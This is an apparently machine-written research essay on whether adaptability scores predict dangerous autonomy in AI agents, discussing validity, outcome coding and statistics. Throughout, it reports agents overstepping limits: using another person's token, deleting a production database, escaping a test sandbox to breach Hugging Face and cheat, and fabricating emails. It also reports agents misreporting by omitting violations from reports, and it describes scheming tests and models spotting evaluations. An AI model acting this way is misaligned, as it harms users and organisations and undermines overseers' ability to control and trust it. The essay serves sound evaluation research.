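# Testing whether AI agents' adaptability scores predict dangerous autonomy in the real world

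## What an adaptability score claims and what would confirm it

An adaptability score measures how well an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, reaches its goal after meeting an obstacle that nobody told it about. Some researchers look to these scores for evidence about dangerous autonomy, in which an agent carries out harmful or unauthorised actions over many steps without human help. Tests of long, dangerous tasks are expensive to build and run, while an adaptability test can be short and harmless. But using its scores as evidence relies on the prediction that high-scoring agents will behave differently outside the test from low-scoring ones.

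Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes a case in which a user asked the model to open a pull request, a proposal to merge code changes, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model had no valid login there. It searched an internal system, found an access token that someone had misplaced, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to someone else. It could have stopped and reported the failure, asked the user to log in, or looked for a permitted route, such as saving the changes in a file for the user to submit.

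The permitted workaround and the borrowed token require much the same ability, which is adaptability. The agent has to notice that its plan has failed, work out why, and make another plan for the same goal. If a test grades only the finished task, an agent that finishes the task using someone else's token gets full marks, while an agent that stops to ask is marked down.

"Adaptability" has other meanings. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses it for any capacity to respond to novel and unexpected circumstances. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, lists an "adaptability delta", the gain in performance when an agent gets a few worked examples. An agent could score well on that without meeting an obstacle. Anthropic's grading is closer to the login case. A second model scores an agent from 1 to 10 on whether it tries something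 different after its approach fails or keeps repeating itself.

### What the tests present

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions or a stated objective, so the agent has to discover the rules and what counts as winning. Everything is unfamiliar from the first move, but nothing breaks. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, study something closer to the failed login. They start from a command-line task that an agent has already solved, find an assumption the solution relied on, and break it without telling the agent. For example, they make the folder where the agent would have saved its results read-only. The instruction and the grading stay the same, and the researchers keep a changed task only if the old solution now fails and an adapted one succeeds. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, in *Precursors, Proxies,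 and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, aimed for short tests. A program generates simple tasks by rule, and one of their tests takes about ten steps where others take hundreds.

Even a single test design can be scored in more than one way. Singh and colleagues define the adaptation gap as the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the changed ones. On their versions of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 75.9% to 46.6%, a gap of 29.3 points, and Mistral-Large-3 fell from 21.1% to 6.9%, a gap of 14.2 points. Mistral-Large-3's gap is smaller only because its success rate started low and had less room to fall, so Singh and colleagues read the gap alongside both success rates. The success rate on the changed tasks matters more for judging risk, because it measures how often the agent succeeds despite the changes.

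GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in roughly 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. When the researchers used the instruction to tell models about the change, the models recovered on average 71.7% of the performance they had lost. Much of the test therefore measures whether an agent can work out the cause of an unexpected failure.

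### From score to risk

The argument that rising adaptability scores mean rising risk rests on two assumptions. The first is that an agent with a high score also overcomes unforeseen obstacles in real settings. The second is that such obstacles are part of what now stops agents from completing dangerous actions. The underlying hypothesis comes from Brown and colleagues, who place adaptability, along with persistence and dexterity, "upstream" of autonomous performance on long tasks.

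Singh and colleagues state that their results cover curated changes in terminal tasks and do not establish that agents adapt reliably in open-ended deployment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They found none with high external validity, meaning good grounds to expect the findings to hold outside the experiment. Their sample covers models up to mid-2025. The researchers who built the changed-environment tests discard tasks that have no solution, so the scores do not show what an agent does when every permitted route is closed, which is when a forbidden route matters most.

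The claim that obstacles hold dangerous autonomy back is also empirical, and harder to test. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Black and colleagues in which leading models passed many component tasks of self-replication but did not yet pose a credible threat of completing the whole process. Unforeseen obstacles could explain that result, but so could the lack of a single essential skill, or small errors that add up over a long task. Dangerous autonomy may also be limited because agents don't attempt the dangerous action or because people don't give them the access it requires. Where those are the main limits, better adaptability changes little until they loosen.

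The conclusion follows only if everything else stays equal, which is a further empirical assumption, since new models come with new training and safeguards as well as new skills. A rising score also helps as a warning only if it rises early enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object that nobody has shown that the supposed precursors of dangerous capabilities appear first or leave time to act. A single advance in training could raise both kinds of capability at once.

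### Reliability and validity

Psychological testing theory has names for the separate things a score must get right, and *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies several of them to tests of AI agents.

A score is reliable if an agent gets similar results each time it repeats the same tasks with the same settings. If it scores 70 on Monday and 40 on Thursday, neither number is much use. An agent's settings include its harness, the software that manages the model's memory and tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. A score therefore describes a model and harness together, and a low score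 may only mean that the testers did not draw out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue more generally that capability tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

A reliable score can still be wrong. In Caban's example, a panel of raters watches an agent deal with a badly simulated user and agrees perfectly on its marks, but the simulation gives them all a distorted picture of the agent.

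Concurrent validity is agreement with another measure taken at about the same time. For example, Brown and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between a simple adaptability test and SWE-bench, a test of software repair. This result relates the adaptability test only to another test, and that test measures software repair rather than dangerous autonomy.

A score has predictive validity if it predicts an outcome observed later. Suppose researchers score twenty agents in January and then, until June, count the actions each agent takes that its user or operator did not authorise, per thousand hours of use. If the agents with higher scores have higher rates, the score has some predictive validity for that outcome. The chain needs this kind of evidence. Uuk and colleagues excluded comparison with an outside standard from their review because no established gold-standard measures exist for the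 properties they studied.

An adaptability score has incremental validity if it improves a prediction already based on general capability. GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 scored almost the same on one of Singh and colleagues' sets of original tasks, at 94.5% and 92.7%, but they scored 61.9% and 74.7% on the changed versions. The adaptability test evidently measures something that the ordinary one does not. For incremental validity, measuring it must also improve the forecast of the real outcome. In the imagined study, agents like Kimi-2.6 would have to take unsanctioned actions at a different rate from equally capable agents that adapt less well.

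### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Capability is what an agent can do. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Opportunity is what its situation allows: its permissions and tools, the obstacles it meets, and how often anyone uses it. An adaptability score measures capability, and the frequency of harm depends on all of these. In simplified form,

unsanctioned actions = runs × P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given opportunity) × P(success, given attempt).

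Suppose that in 1% of a million runs, an agent meets an obstacle that it could get around with a forbidden action. If it tries the forbidden action in 2% of those cases and succeeds half the time, it completes 100 forbidden actions. A more adaptable successor that succeeds three-quarters of the time would complete 150. If that successor also tries the forbidden action in only 0.2% of those cases, it would complete 15, even though its adaptability score is higher.

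The factors are not independent, however, and this is the best reason to take the score seriously. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with ordinary faults, such as missing files, refused permissions and dead web links, with no attacker involved. In 64.9% of 2,000 such runs, the agent did at least one thing, such as raising its own system privileges or sending unsolicited emails, that language-model graders checked by experts rated as medium or high in severity. Agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports. Harmful steps came to 0.41 per thousand in successful runs without faults and 66.8 per thousand in runs with faults, so the faults seem to cause the behaviour. Five of the thirteen kinds of behaviour became steadily more common in more capable OpenAI models, including searching beyond the task and circumventing blocks on remote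 access. An agent that can find more ways round an obstacle also finds more that are forbidden. The comparison between models rests on fewer runs than the 64.9% figure, and that figure is not a rate of serious harm, because it covers a wide range of behaviours.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public product's safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Yet Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, while TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% for Sol. OpenAI was testing its own models in one kind of situation, and the result cannot show that Astra's true rate is zero. If the results are roughly right, though, the propensity to exceed authorisation fell from Sol to Astra even as capability rose.

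In Anthropic's tests of coding scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 was more adaptable than its predecessor and better at avoiding destructive actions. But in graphical desktop tasks that the testers had made impossible, it used unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged them. For example, when the email it was supposed to forward did not exist, it sometimes wrote one and sent it. Nobody could have predicted from the adaptability grade alone whether unsanctioned actions would increase or decrease.

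Measuring propensity directly would help, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can yet do it robustly. Testers can place an agent where it could misbehave without apparent risk of detection. Misbehaviour would tell them something about the agent's propensities, but good behaviour is harder to interpret because the agent may have recognised the test.

### Where proof could come from

Confirmation has to come from outside the test, and there are four possible sources. Incident records contain actual events, such as the borrowed GitHub token, but only those that somebody noticed and reported. Deployment data, meaning logs and statistics from actual use, can show both the events and the number of runs or hours in which they occurred. For instance, Anthropic ran an automated monitor on a sample of about 10% of Claude Opus 4.6's actions during internal use and found occasional further cases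 of aggressive token-gathering. Expert estimates can put figures on harms that have not happened, but they rest on judgement. Forecasting records show whether people's predictions about AI were right, and could show whether knowing the scores made those predictions more accurate.

All of these face a dilemma because the best proof that a score predicts dangerous autonomy would be the harm itself. Researchers cannot responsibly let agents copy themselves onto strangers' machines to see whether the high scorers succeed. Uuk and colleagues conclude that responsible research may be unable to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. They treat this as a limit on the evidence, not a sign that the capability is absent. Waiting for accidents is no better because, they note, the most severe ones may be impossible to detect, attribute or recover from. A record without catastrophes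 is therefore hard to interpret, since low risk, good safeguards or luck could explain it about equally well.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that weak evidence is a reason to gather more, through independent assessment and incident reporting, rather than dismiss the risk. For a study of adaptability scores, that means testing whether the scores predict milder, more common events, such as an agent using someone else's login, which happen often enough to count. This is a less direct test, because a link between scores and these events is relevant to catastrophe only if the milder events and catastrophe have common causes. That assumption needs separate evidence.

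## Choosing the real-world outcome to predict

Testing whether adaptability scores predict unsanctioned behaviour requires a written rule for what counts as unsanctioned. Psychologists who check hiring tests against job performance call this the criterion problem, because the outcome a test should predict is its criterion. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a report on selection tests for the American armed forces, treats it as the most fundamental problem in such research. The forces had usually checked their aptitude tests against training grades, which were available and fairly reliable. But the grades came mainly from written tests and left out much of the job, such as handling equipment. Brown and colleagues checked their adaptability test against SWE-bench, which is a similar stand-in for the real-world outcome.

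### Fixing the outcome before seeing the data

Choosing the outcome in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever one the adaptability score happens to predict. From the same agent logs, they could count borrowed logins, deleted files or user complaints, over three months or six, and include or exclude attempts that the system refused. If they test ten independent outcomes at the 5% significance level, a score with no predictive value has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of appearing to predict at least one.

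Coders, the people who classify the events, should work from logs that omit the model's name and score, so that their expectations don't influence their classifications. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching note from a society of industrial psychologists, gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after hearing that the employee did well on a reasoning test. Similarly, a coder who knows that an agent scored high on adaptability may interpret its action as a clever evasion, but consider the same action a blunder if another agent did it.

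Medical researchers have a checklist for prediction studies, PROBAST (reproduced in *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of ocular trauma*). It covers whether the researchers used a prespecified or standard outcome definition, excluded the predictors from it, applied it to everyone in a similar way, and determined the outcome without knowing the predictors. Excluding the predictors matters for adaptability because Anthropic's grade rewards an agent for trying something different after a failure. If the outcome were "tried an unusual workaround", the score would predict it almost by definition. Researchers often neglect such precautions, or at least don't report them. In *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, a review of machine-learning research, 79 of the 152 newly developed models lacked information on whether the people who determined the outcome knew the predictors.

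A poorly chosen outcome is still a poor choice if researchers commit to it in advance. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) warns that researchers can register a plan built on a poor proxy for real-world success. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases of tools whose measured performance was a poor guide to their real-world usefulness. In one, the developers optimised for insurers' costs rather than patients' needs, and the system enrolled too few Black patients. Publishing that choice beforehand would have made it easier to criticise, but it would still have been the wrong choice for patients.

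### Three candidates

Of the plausible outcomes, unaided success on real tasks that hit an obstacle is the most frequent and the furthest from harm. A coder includes a task if someone wanted the work done, a necessary step failed for a reason the instructions did not mention, and repeating the step did not help. The agent succeeds unaided if the result passes the check the user would normally apply and nobody gave the agent a hint, granted it permission or repaired anything after the failure.

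Obstacles of this kind are probably routine wherever an organisation restricts its software. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents under restrictions modelled on those of large organisations. The strictest setting took away administrator rights, limited network access and made most files read-only. The standard solutions to 39 of 89 tasks stopped working. The researchers found permitted solutions for 32 and concluded that the other seven had none. The agents' success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points.

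Task success doesn't show how the agent succeeded. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should treat agents that take dangerous steps on the way to success differently from agents that don't, because a test exists to predict behaviour elsewhere. They also consider the objection that "a win is a win", since even an unforeseen shortcut is evidence of capability. The objection seems right for a measure of capability, so a coder can count success by any route, as long as the coder also records the route. The automatic check for success can also be wrong. On one of Davidovich and colleagues' tasks, the measured success rate under the strictest restrictions rose from 0% to 80.6% after the researchers repaired the check.

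Unsanctioned actions taken to get past an obstacle are rarer and closer to dangerous autonomy. To count, an action must come after an obstacle recorded in the log and be one that would help the agent get past it. It must also either break a rule or instruction in force at the time, or use or affect an account, system, person or data outside what the agent was given for the task.

Coders judge the action and ignore the motive, which is hard to infer even from an agent's written reasoning. *Trilemma* (2026) describes experiments in which agents negotiated with colleagues over a workplace chat service and rarely described their misleading messages as deception. A monitor looking for a stated intention to deceive would have missed most of these messages.

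The definition must also specify how to treat failed attempts. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) gave coding agents repair tasks with blockers such as a write-protected source folder. It counts an agent's requests to guess passwords, read protected credentials or disable tests even if the system refuses them. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) counts a violation only when the agent has changed a protected item, for instance by releasing a payment that lacks an approval. A study should record refused and completed actions separately because they reflect different steps toward harm.

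When only outside help could remove the blocker, 18.0% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's runs and 4.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's contained at least one unsafe request. Lee and colleagues' twelve models broke rules written in internal documents in 32.2% of runs on average, and in 43.6% when the harness pressed them to keep working. Rates per ordinary run would be much lower, because both teams built the obstacle into the task and Lee and colleagues left no permitted way to finish it.

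In checks on 216 runs of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. Two coders might still disagree about whether this is trespass or an efficient shortcut. Under the definition above, it counts only if a rule forbade it or the agent lacked authorised access. The definition excludes damage an agent does within its permissions and misconduct that no obstacle prompted.

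Realised harm is the most direct outcome to predict, but also the rarest. A coder counts an event if an identifiable person or organisation lost life, health, money, data or a working service, and the loss would not have happened without the agent's action. Coders also need a minimum size of loss. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, a risk is "catastrophic" only if one incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A study with that threshold would probably have nothing to count. A lower threshold would include more events, but any count of harms leaves out near misses, including those where only luck prevented the damage.

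Unsanctioned actions are a better main outcome than task success or harm, because they are frequent enough to count and already involve an agent exceeding its authority. SIOP recommends using several criteria, so task success and harm can serve as secondary outcomes. Measuring task success would help check that the score reflects a skill that matters outside the test, and measuring harm would help check that the unsanctioned actions matter.

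### From obstacle to harm

The earlier formula for unsanctioned actions extends to harm with one more factor, the chance that nobody stops the action in time:

expected harms = exposure × P(obstacle) × P(harmful attempt given obstacle) × P(success given attempt) × P(not stopped given success)

Exposure is the number of runs. Success means the harmful action takes effect, and "not stopped" means no person or safeguard contains it before someone suffers a loss. The formula allows one obstacle per run and counts small and large harms equally. A count of attempts, including refused ones, depends only on the factors up to the attempt. A count of completed actions also depends on success, and a count of harms depends on all five factors.

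Adaptability mainly affects P(success given attempt), because an agent trying to get past a refused login needs the skill that an adaptability test measures. The other factors depend more on other things. People decide how much they use an agent, and its setting largely determines how many obstacles it meets. Davidovich and colleagues, for example, created new obstacles for the same agents by tightening the restrictions. Whether anyone stops an action in time depends heavily on permissions, backups and alert staff.

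How often agents attempt unsafe actions can change while their ability stays much the same. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a tool for handing a problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. Among runs in which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help, the share that went on to include an unsafe request fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. No model's success rate on unblocked repair tasks changed by more than 3.9 percentage points.

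The separation is not perfect. A more adaptable agent may think of more forbidden routes, as the results of Jha and colleagues suggest, or it may find a permitted route and never attempt a forbidden one. It may also be harder to stop, because a safeguard is one more obstacle to work around. A study therefore has to measure these factors rather than assume they stay constant.

In a hypothetical example, a company replaces one agent with another that has a higher adaptability score and succeeds twice as often in harmful attempts. At the same time, the company adds confirmation steps and better backups.

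| | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (runs) | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| P(obstacle) | 5% | 5% |
| P(harmful attempt given obstacle) | 1% | 1% |
| P(success given attempt) | 30% | 60% |
| P(not stopped given success) | 40% | 10% |
| Harmful actions that take effect | 300 | 600 |
| Expected harms | 120 | 60 |

The later, more adaptable agent causes half as many harms as its predecessor (60 instead of 120), but twice as many of its harmful actions take effect, so the comparison depends on which of these researchers count. The later agent would have caused 240 harms under the old safeguards. If customers used it three times as much under the new safeguards, it would cause 180 harms, more than its predecessor, even though the harm per run had halved.

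### Deficiency and contamination

An outcome is deficient if it misses part of what researchers care about, and contaminated if it also reflects something else. Training grades had both faults. They left out the handling of equipment, and because they were based largely on written assessments, they may have depended more on verbal ability than the job did. The National Research Council adds that contamination does the most damage when the irrelevant influence is correlated with the test score.

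A count of incidents involving AI agents likely reflects more than how dangerous each agent is. Capable models tend to attract more users, and more use produces more incidents even if the rate per run stays the same. Newer models may have both higher scores and better safeguards, which would lower the count, and some safeguards prevent a study from observing the outcome at all. Counts of press reports also depend on publicity. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) reports that a founder's post about an agent deleting his company's data had 6 million views within days. A count of press reports would miss a similar accident at a company that kept quiet.

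Dividing by exposure helps correct for differences in use, and counting from logs helps correct for differences in publicity, but neither separates obedience from inability. In Lee and colleagues' results, gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool at all, so some of its apparent obedience was only failure to do the task. In a group that includes such agents, an adaptability score could "predict" violations merely by identifying which agents can use the tools. Lee and colleagues also ran each task without a rule forbidding the action. Researchers could use such a control to compare agents only on tasks where each had shown it could carry out the action when allowed.

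Deficiency is worst when the missing part is related to the adaptability score. Lee and colleagues' agents often left the violation out of their final reports, so coders who rely on those reports will undercount violations. If adaptable agents also leave fewer traces, the undercount will be largest for the agents of most concern. Pass-or-fail results also hide how serious a failure was. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code. A simple failure rate counts the two alike.

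A total of all unsanctioned actions has a related problem, because it counts a borrowed login the same as a deleted database. Severity grades would help, but some existing scales are hard to apply to real events. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes a grade for agents that consider an unethical strategy in their reasoning and then reject it. People who grade incidents from reports can rarely see that reasoning, so grades based on what was lost are more practical.

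### When a test reaches the real world

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts that the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. It is debatable whether such an event counts as a real-world outcome or a test result. The same is true of results that testers obtain with a model's safeguards switched off.

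The intrusion arguably counts as a real-world outcome because the victim was an outside company and the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability that no tester had planted. CSIS also points out that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real conditions, so an escape provides evidence that a contained test does not. A California State Assembly document on SB 53 offers a partial precedent. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" excludes a model's deception of its developer during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but has no such exclusion for loss of control that causes death or injury. Safeguards also change from month to month and can fail, so results without them may reflect the underlying agent more consistently.

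On the other hand, testers choose unusually hard tasks and run many more of them than usual, so the rate of misconduct in a test may differ from the rate among customers. The set-up also affects how serious the misconduct is. *Trilemma* reports no escapes from isolated environments and only a handful of outright fabrications, which is far milder behaviour than in the public incidents of 2026. *Trilemma* attributes this mainly to vague, benign tasks, to agents that could act only against colleagues, and to a setting unlike the coding and cybersecurity tasks on which developers train models. Switching safeguards off also removes part of what the last factor in the formula measures. If the outcome is another contained test, a correlation shows only concurrent validity.

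The objections are persuasive about rates but not about whether the harm was real. Researchers should count the Hugging Face intrusion as a realised harm but measure its exposure in test runs, and leave it out of the rate of incidents per hour of customer use. A simulated attack with safeguards off is evidence about whether agents attempt attacks and succeed, but it is not a harm. Researchers should set these rules in advance too, and report results with and without events that began in tests.

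### A coding sheet for one event

The deletion that NDTV reported happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The entries below draw on NDTV and on Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, which both rely on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

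| Field | What the coder records | The PocketOS event |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | The step that failed, with the evidence for it | A credential mismatch during routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes |
| Foreseen? | Whether the agent's instructions or documents mentioned the obstacle: yes, no or unclear | Unclear; the press accounts mention no warning |
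| Route taken | Each action after the obstacle, including refused attempts | Searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume |
| Authorisation | Permitted, forbidden or not addressed; separately, whether the system technically allowed the action | Unsanctioned: the token was for managing web domains, and nobody had asked for a deletion. The system allowed it |
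| Result | Whether the agent got past the obstacle, and what anyone had lost by a fixed date | Getting past the obstacle: unclear. The live database and its backups disappeared and customers lost access to bookings; the company later recovered the data |
| Who stopped it? | The agent, a person, a safeguard or nobody, plus any failed attempts to stop it | Nobody; the deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation |

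Two coders might disagree about whether the deletion was forbidden. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, but the agent had deleted the data through the hosting company's interface, so one coder could enter "forbidden" and the other "not addressed". The event counts as unsanctioned either way, because the agent used access that it had not been given for the task. In a case described in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a volunteer maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a post accusing him of discrimination. The post also counts as unsanctioned, even if nobody had forbidden it, because the agent's task was to contribute code.

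How a coder classifies the PocketOS incident depends on when they record it. Soon after the deletion, the company had only a three-month-old backup, so a coder would have recorded a lasting loss of data, while one who waited for the recovery would record a temporary loss. The incident also complicates the link between adaptability and harm. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy, though its account is weak evidence of why it acted. A more capable agent might have checked first and done no harm.

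The last field needs room for failed interventions because *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also describes incidents in which users tried to redirect an agent and only action from outside the interaction ended the behaviour. Two people should fill in the sheet independently, discuss their differences, and publish how often their answers matched before the discussion. If a language model does the coding, its labels should be checked for accuracy as well as consistency, because it can repeat its own mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested consistency by having their model label 21 runs twice, and the labels matched in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the item. To check accuracy, Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing a model's labels with human ones, where possible on cases that weren't used to write the rules.

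## Checking the score against other tests

Counting unsanctioned actions takes months of use and access to logs that mostly belong to companies. Comparing an adaptability score with results from other tests can take days, so it is a sensible first check. If agents that do well on one adaptability test do badly on another with different obstacles, at least one of the tests is probably measuring something else. Agreement between tests is weaker evidence that a score is valid, because tests can agree for reasons unrelated to what agents do in actual use.

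Psychologists look for two kinds of evidence when they compare tests, and Caban applies both to tests of AI agents. Convergent evidence is a correlation with measures of related things, and discriminant evidence is the lack of a correlation with measures of unrelated things. An adaptability score should correlate strongly with another adaptability test and much less with a test of factual recall. If it correlates strongly with everything, it probably measures general capability.

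The most useful comparison would be with a test of dangerous autonomy, but few exist. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none about self-replication, autonomous AI development or evading human oversight. There are some specialised tests, such as Black and colleagues' self-replication benchmark, but most available comparisons are with tests of ordinary work.

### A correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench

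A major argument for short tests is that they cost less. Song, Sutawika and colleagues note in *PACE* that a single evaluation on a benchmark such as SWE-bench can cost thousands of dollars and take days. Brown and colleagues add that long tasks draw on many interwoven skills, which makes it hard to predict how capabilities will develop. In work listed at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, they replace long tasks with simple proxy tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability.

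The adaptability test behind the 0.95 correlation is based on developmental psychology, the study of how abilities emerge as children grow. (A correlation of 1 means that all the models' results lie on a single rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.) Three other proxy tests had correlations above 0.8 with SWE-bench. The ten-step test also correlated strongly with many tests that take far longer.

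Brown and colleagues then used the proxy results to predict SWE-bench scores. The predictions were correct, but their large error bars make this less impressive. For example, a forecast of 50%, plus or minus 30 percentage points, is right for any agent that scores between 20% and 80%. The researchers describe the method as preliminary and suggest that more models and proxy tests would improve it.

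SWE-bench has also lost standing since then. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit concluded that SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened for quality, was no longer a good measure of coding ability. The research organisation Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" that September. Such problems are common. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. The flawed tasks included a set on airline booking, where agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

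Random marking errors usually weaken a correlation, so they are unlikely to explain one as high as 0.95. Leaked answers are a more plausible explanation. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. If the stronger models in a comparison have also seen more of the answers, the leak could strengthen the correlation with any other test that stronger models do well on. It is unclear whether this affected the models Brown and colleagues used, because OpenAI's audit came later.

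### The uncertainty around the correlation

The abstract by Brown and colleagues does not give the number of models, which largely determines how precise the correlation is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there were ten. The usual method, Fisher's transformation, converts the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.95 / 0.05) ≈ 1.83

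The standard error on this scale is 1/√(n − 3), or about 0.38 for ten models. The 95% interval is 1.83 ± 1.96 × 0.38, or about 1.09 to 2.57, which converts back to correlations from about 0.80 to 0.99. The adaptability score would account for 64% of the variation in SWE-bench scores at the lower end and about 98% at the upper end.

Even this interval is probably too narrow. The formula treats the models as independent, but models from the same developer tend to share training data and methods. If ten related models carried only as much information as six unrelated ones, the interval would run from about 0.60 to 0.99. Brown and colleagues also tried several proxy tests, and the highest of several correlations is probably partly due to luck, so a repeat with new models would probably give a lower figure. A correlation of 0.60 would still be respectable, so sampling error alone is no reason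 to dismiss the result. A study of real-world outcomes would probably need more agents, because weaker correlations are harder to detect.

### What remains after general capability

A bigger problem for the 0.95 is that more capable models do better on most tests. If that fully explains the figure, the adaptability test adds nothing to a forecast based on general capability, which means it has no incremental validity.

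A partial correlation helps to check this. It removes from both scores whatever general capability predicts and then correlates what is left. If A is adaptability, S is the SWE-bench score and G is general capability, then

r(A,S given G) = [r(A,S) − r(A,G) × r(S,G)] / √{[1 − r(A,G)²] × [1 − r(S,G)²]}

Suppose that general capability correlates at 0.95 with adaptability and at 0.97 with SWE-bench. These two values are invented for illustration. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.0285, and the denominator is √(0.0975 × 0.0591) ≈ 0.0759, so the partial correlation is about 0.38. General capability alone would explain 94.1% of the variation in SWE-bench scores, and adding adaptability would raise this to 94.9%.

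Small changes in the inputs make a large difference:

| Assumed correlation of adaptability with general capability | Partial correlation of adaptability with SWE-bench |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 0.98 | −0.01 |

With only ten models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.38 would run from about −0.38 to 0.83. Such a study would not show whether the adaptability test was very useful or added nothing.

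Adaptability could be important even if the partial correlation is low. Brown and colleagues suggest that it contributes to good performance on long tasks. If it also contributes to a high general-capability score, then controlling for general capability removes part of its effect. The partial correlation shows only how much a forecaster gains by adding the adaptability test. Singh and colleagues found a difference in adaptability between two almost equally capable models, which gives some reason to expect a gain.

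The adaptability score should also be compared with cheaper tests. Song and colleagues investigate whether a small, carefully chosen set of questions that involve no agent can predict results on agent benchmarks. If it can, an adaptability test would have to outperform those questions to be worth running. The same question applies to expensive tests, and *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) examines what long tasks add to the results of matched short ones.

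Scores on two tests can also agree because agents treat both as tests. METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI models can do on their own, summarises a study of this problem in its *Notes*. Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models increasingly tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. An agent might therefore try its hardest on every capability test, behave carefully on every alignment test, and do neither in ordinary use. Correlations among capability tests would not reveal this.

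### Apollo Research's back-test

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes a check closer to how adaptability scores are meant to be used. Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, in which a model deceives or undermines people to pursue its own goals. In May 2024 it built tests of two abilities that it thought scheming required, and in December it published tests of scheming itself. It could then see whether the earlier tests would have given a useful warning.

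The first precursor ability was self-reasoning, or the model reasoning about itself to finish a task. In one test, the model must write an email containing a particular word, but a safety filter garbles the word. The model has to notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. The second was theory of mind, or keeping track of what someone else knows. For example, the model orders supplies for a party where the parents will learn their baby's sex, and it must keep the doctor's result from the user who asked for help.

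The scheming tests gave a model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users wanted something different. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, with progressively fewer hints. The easy version of the filter test told the model that the filter existed and which file listed the forbidden words. The medium version suggested printing the word to see what happened, and the hard version had no hint. The hard version is much like an adaptability test because the agent meets an obstacle that nobody mentioned.

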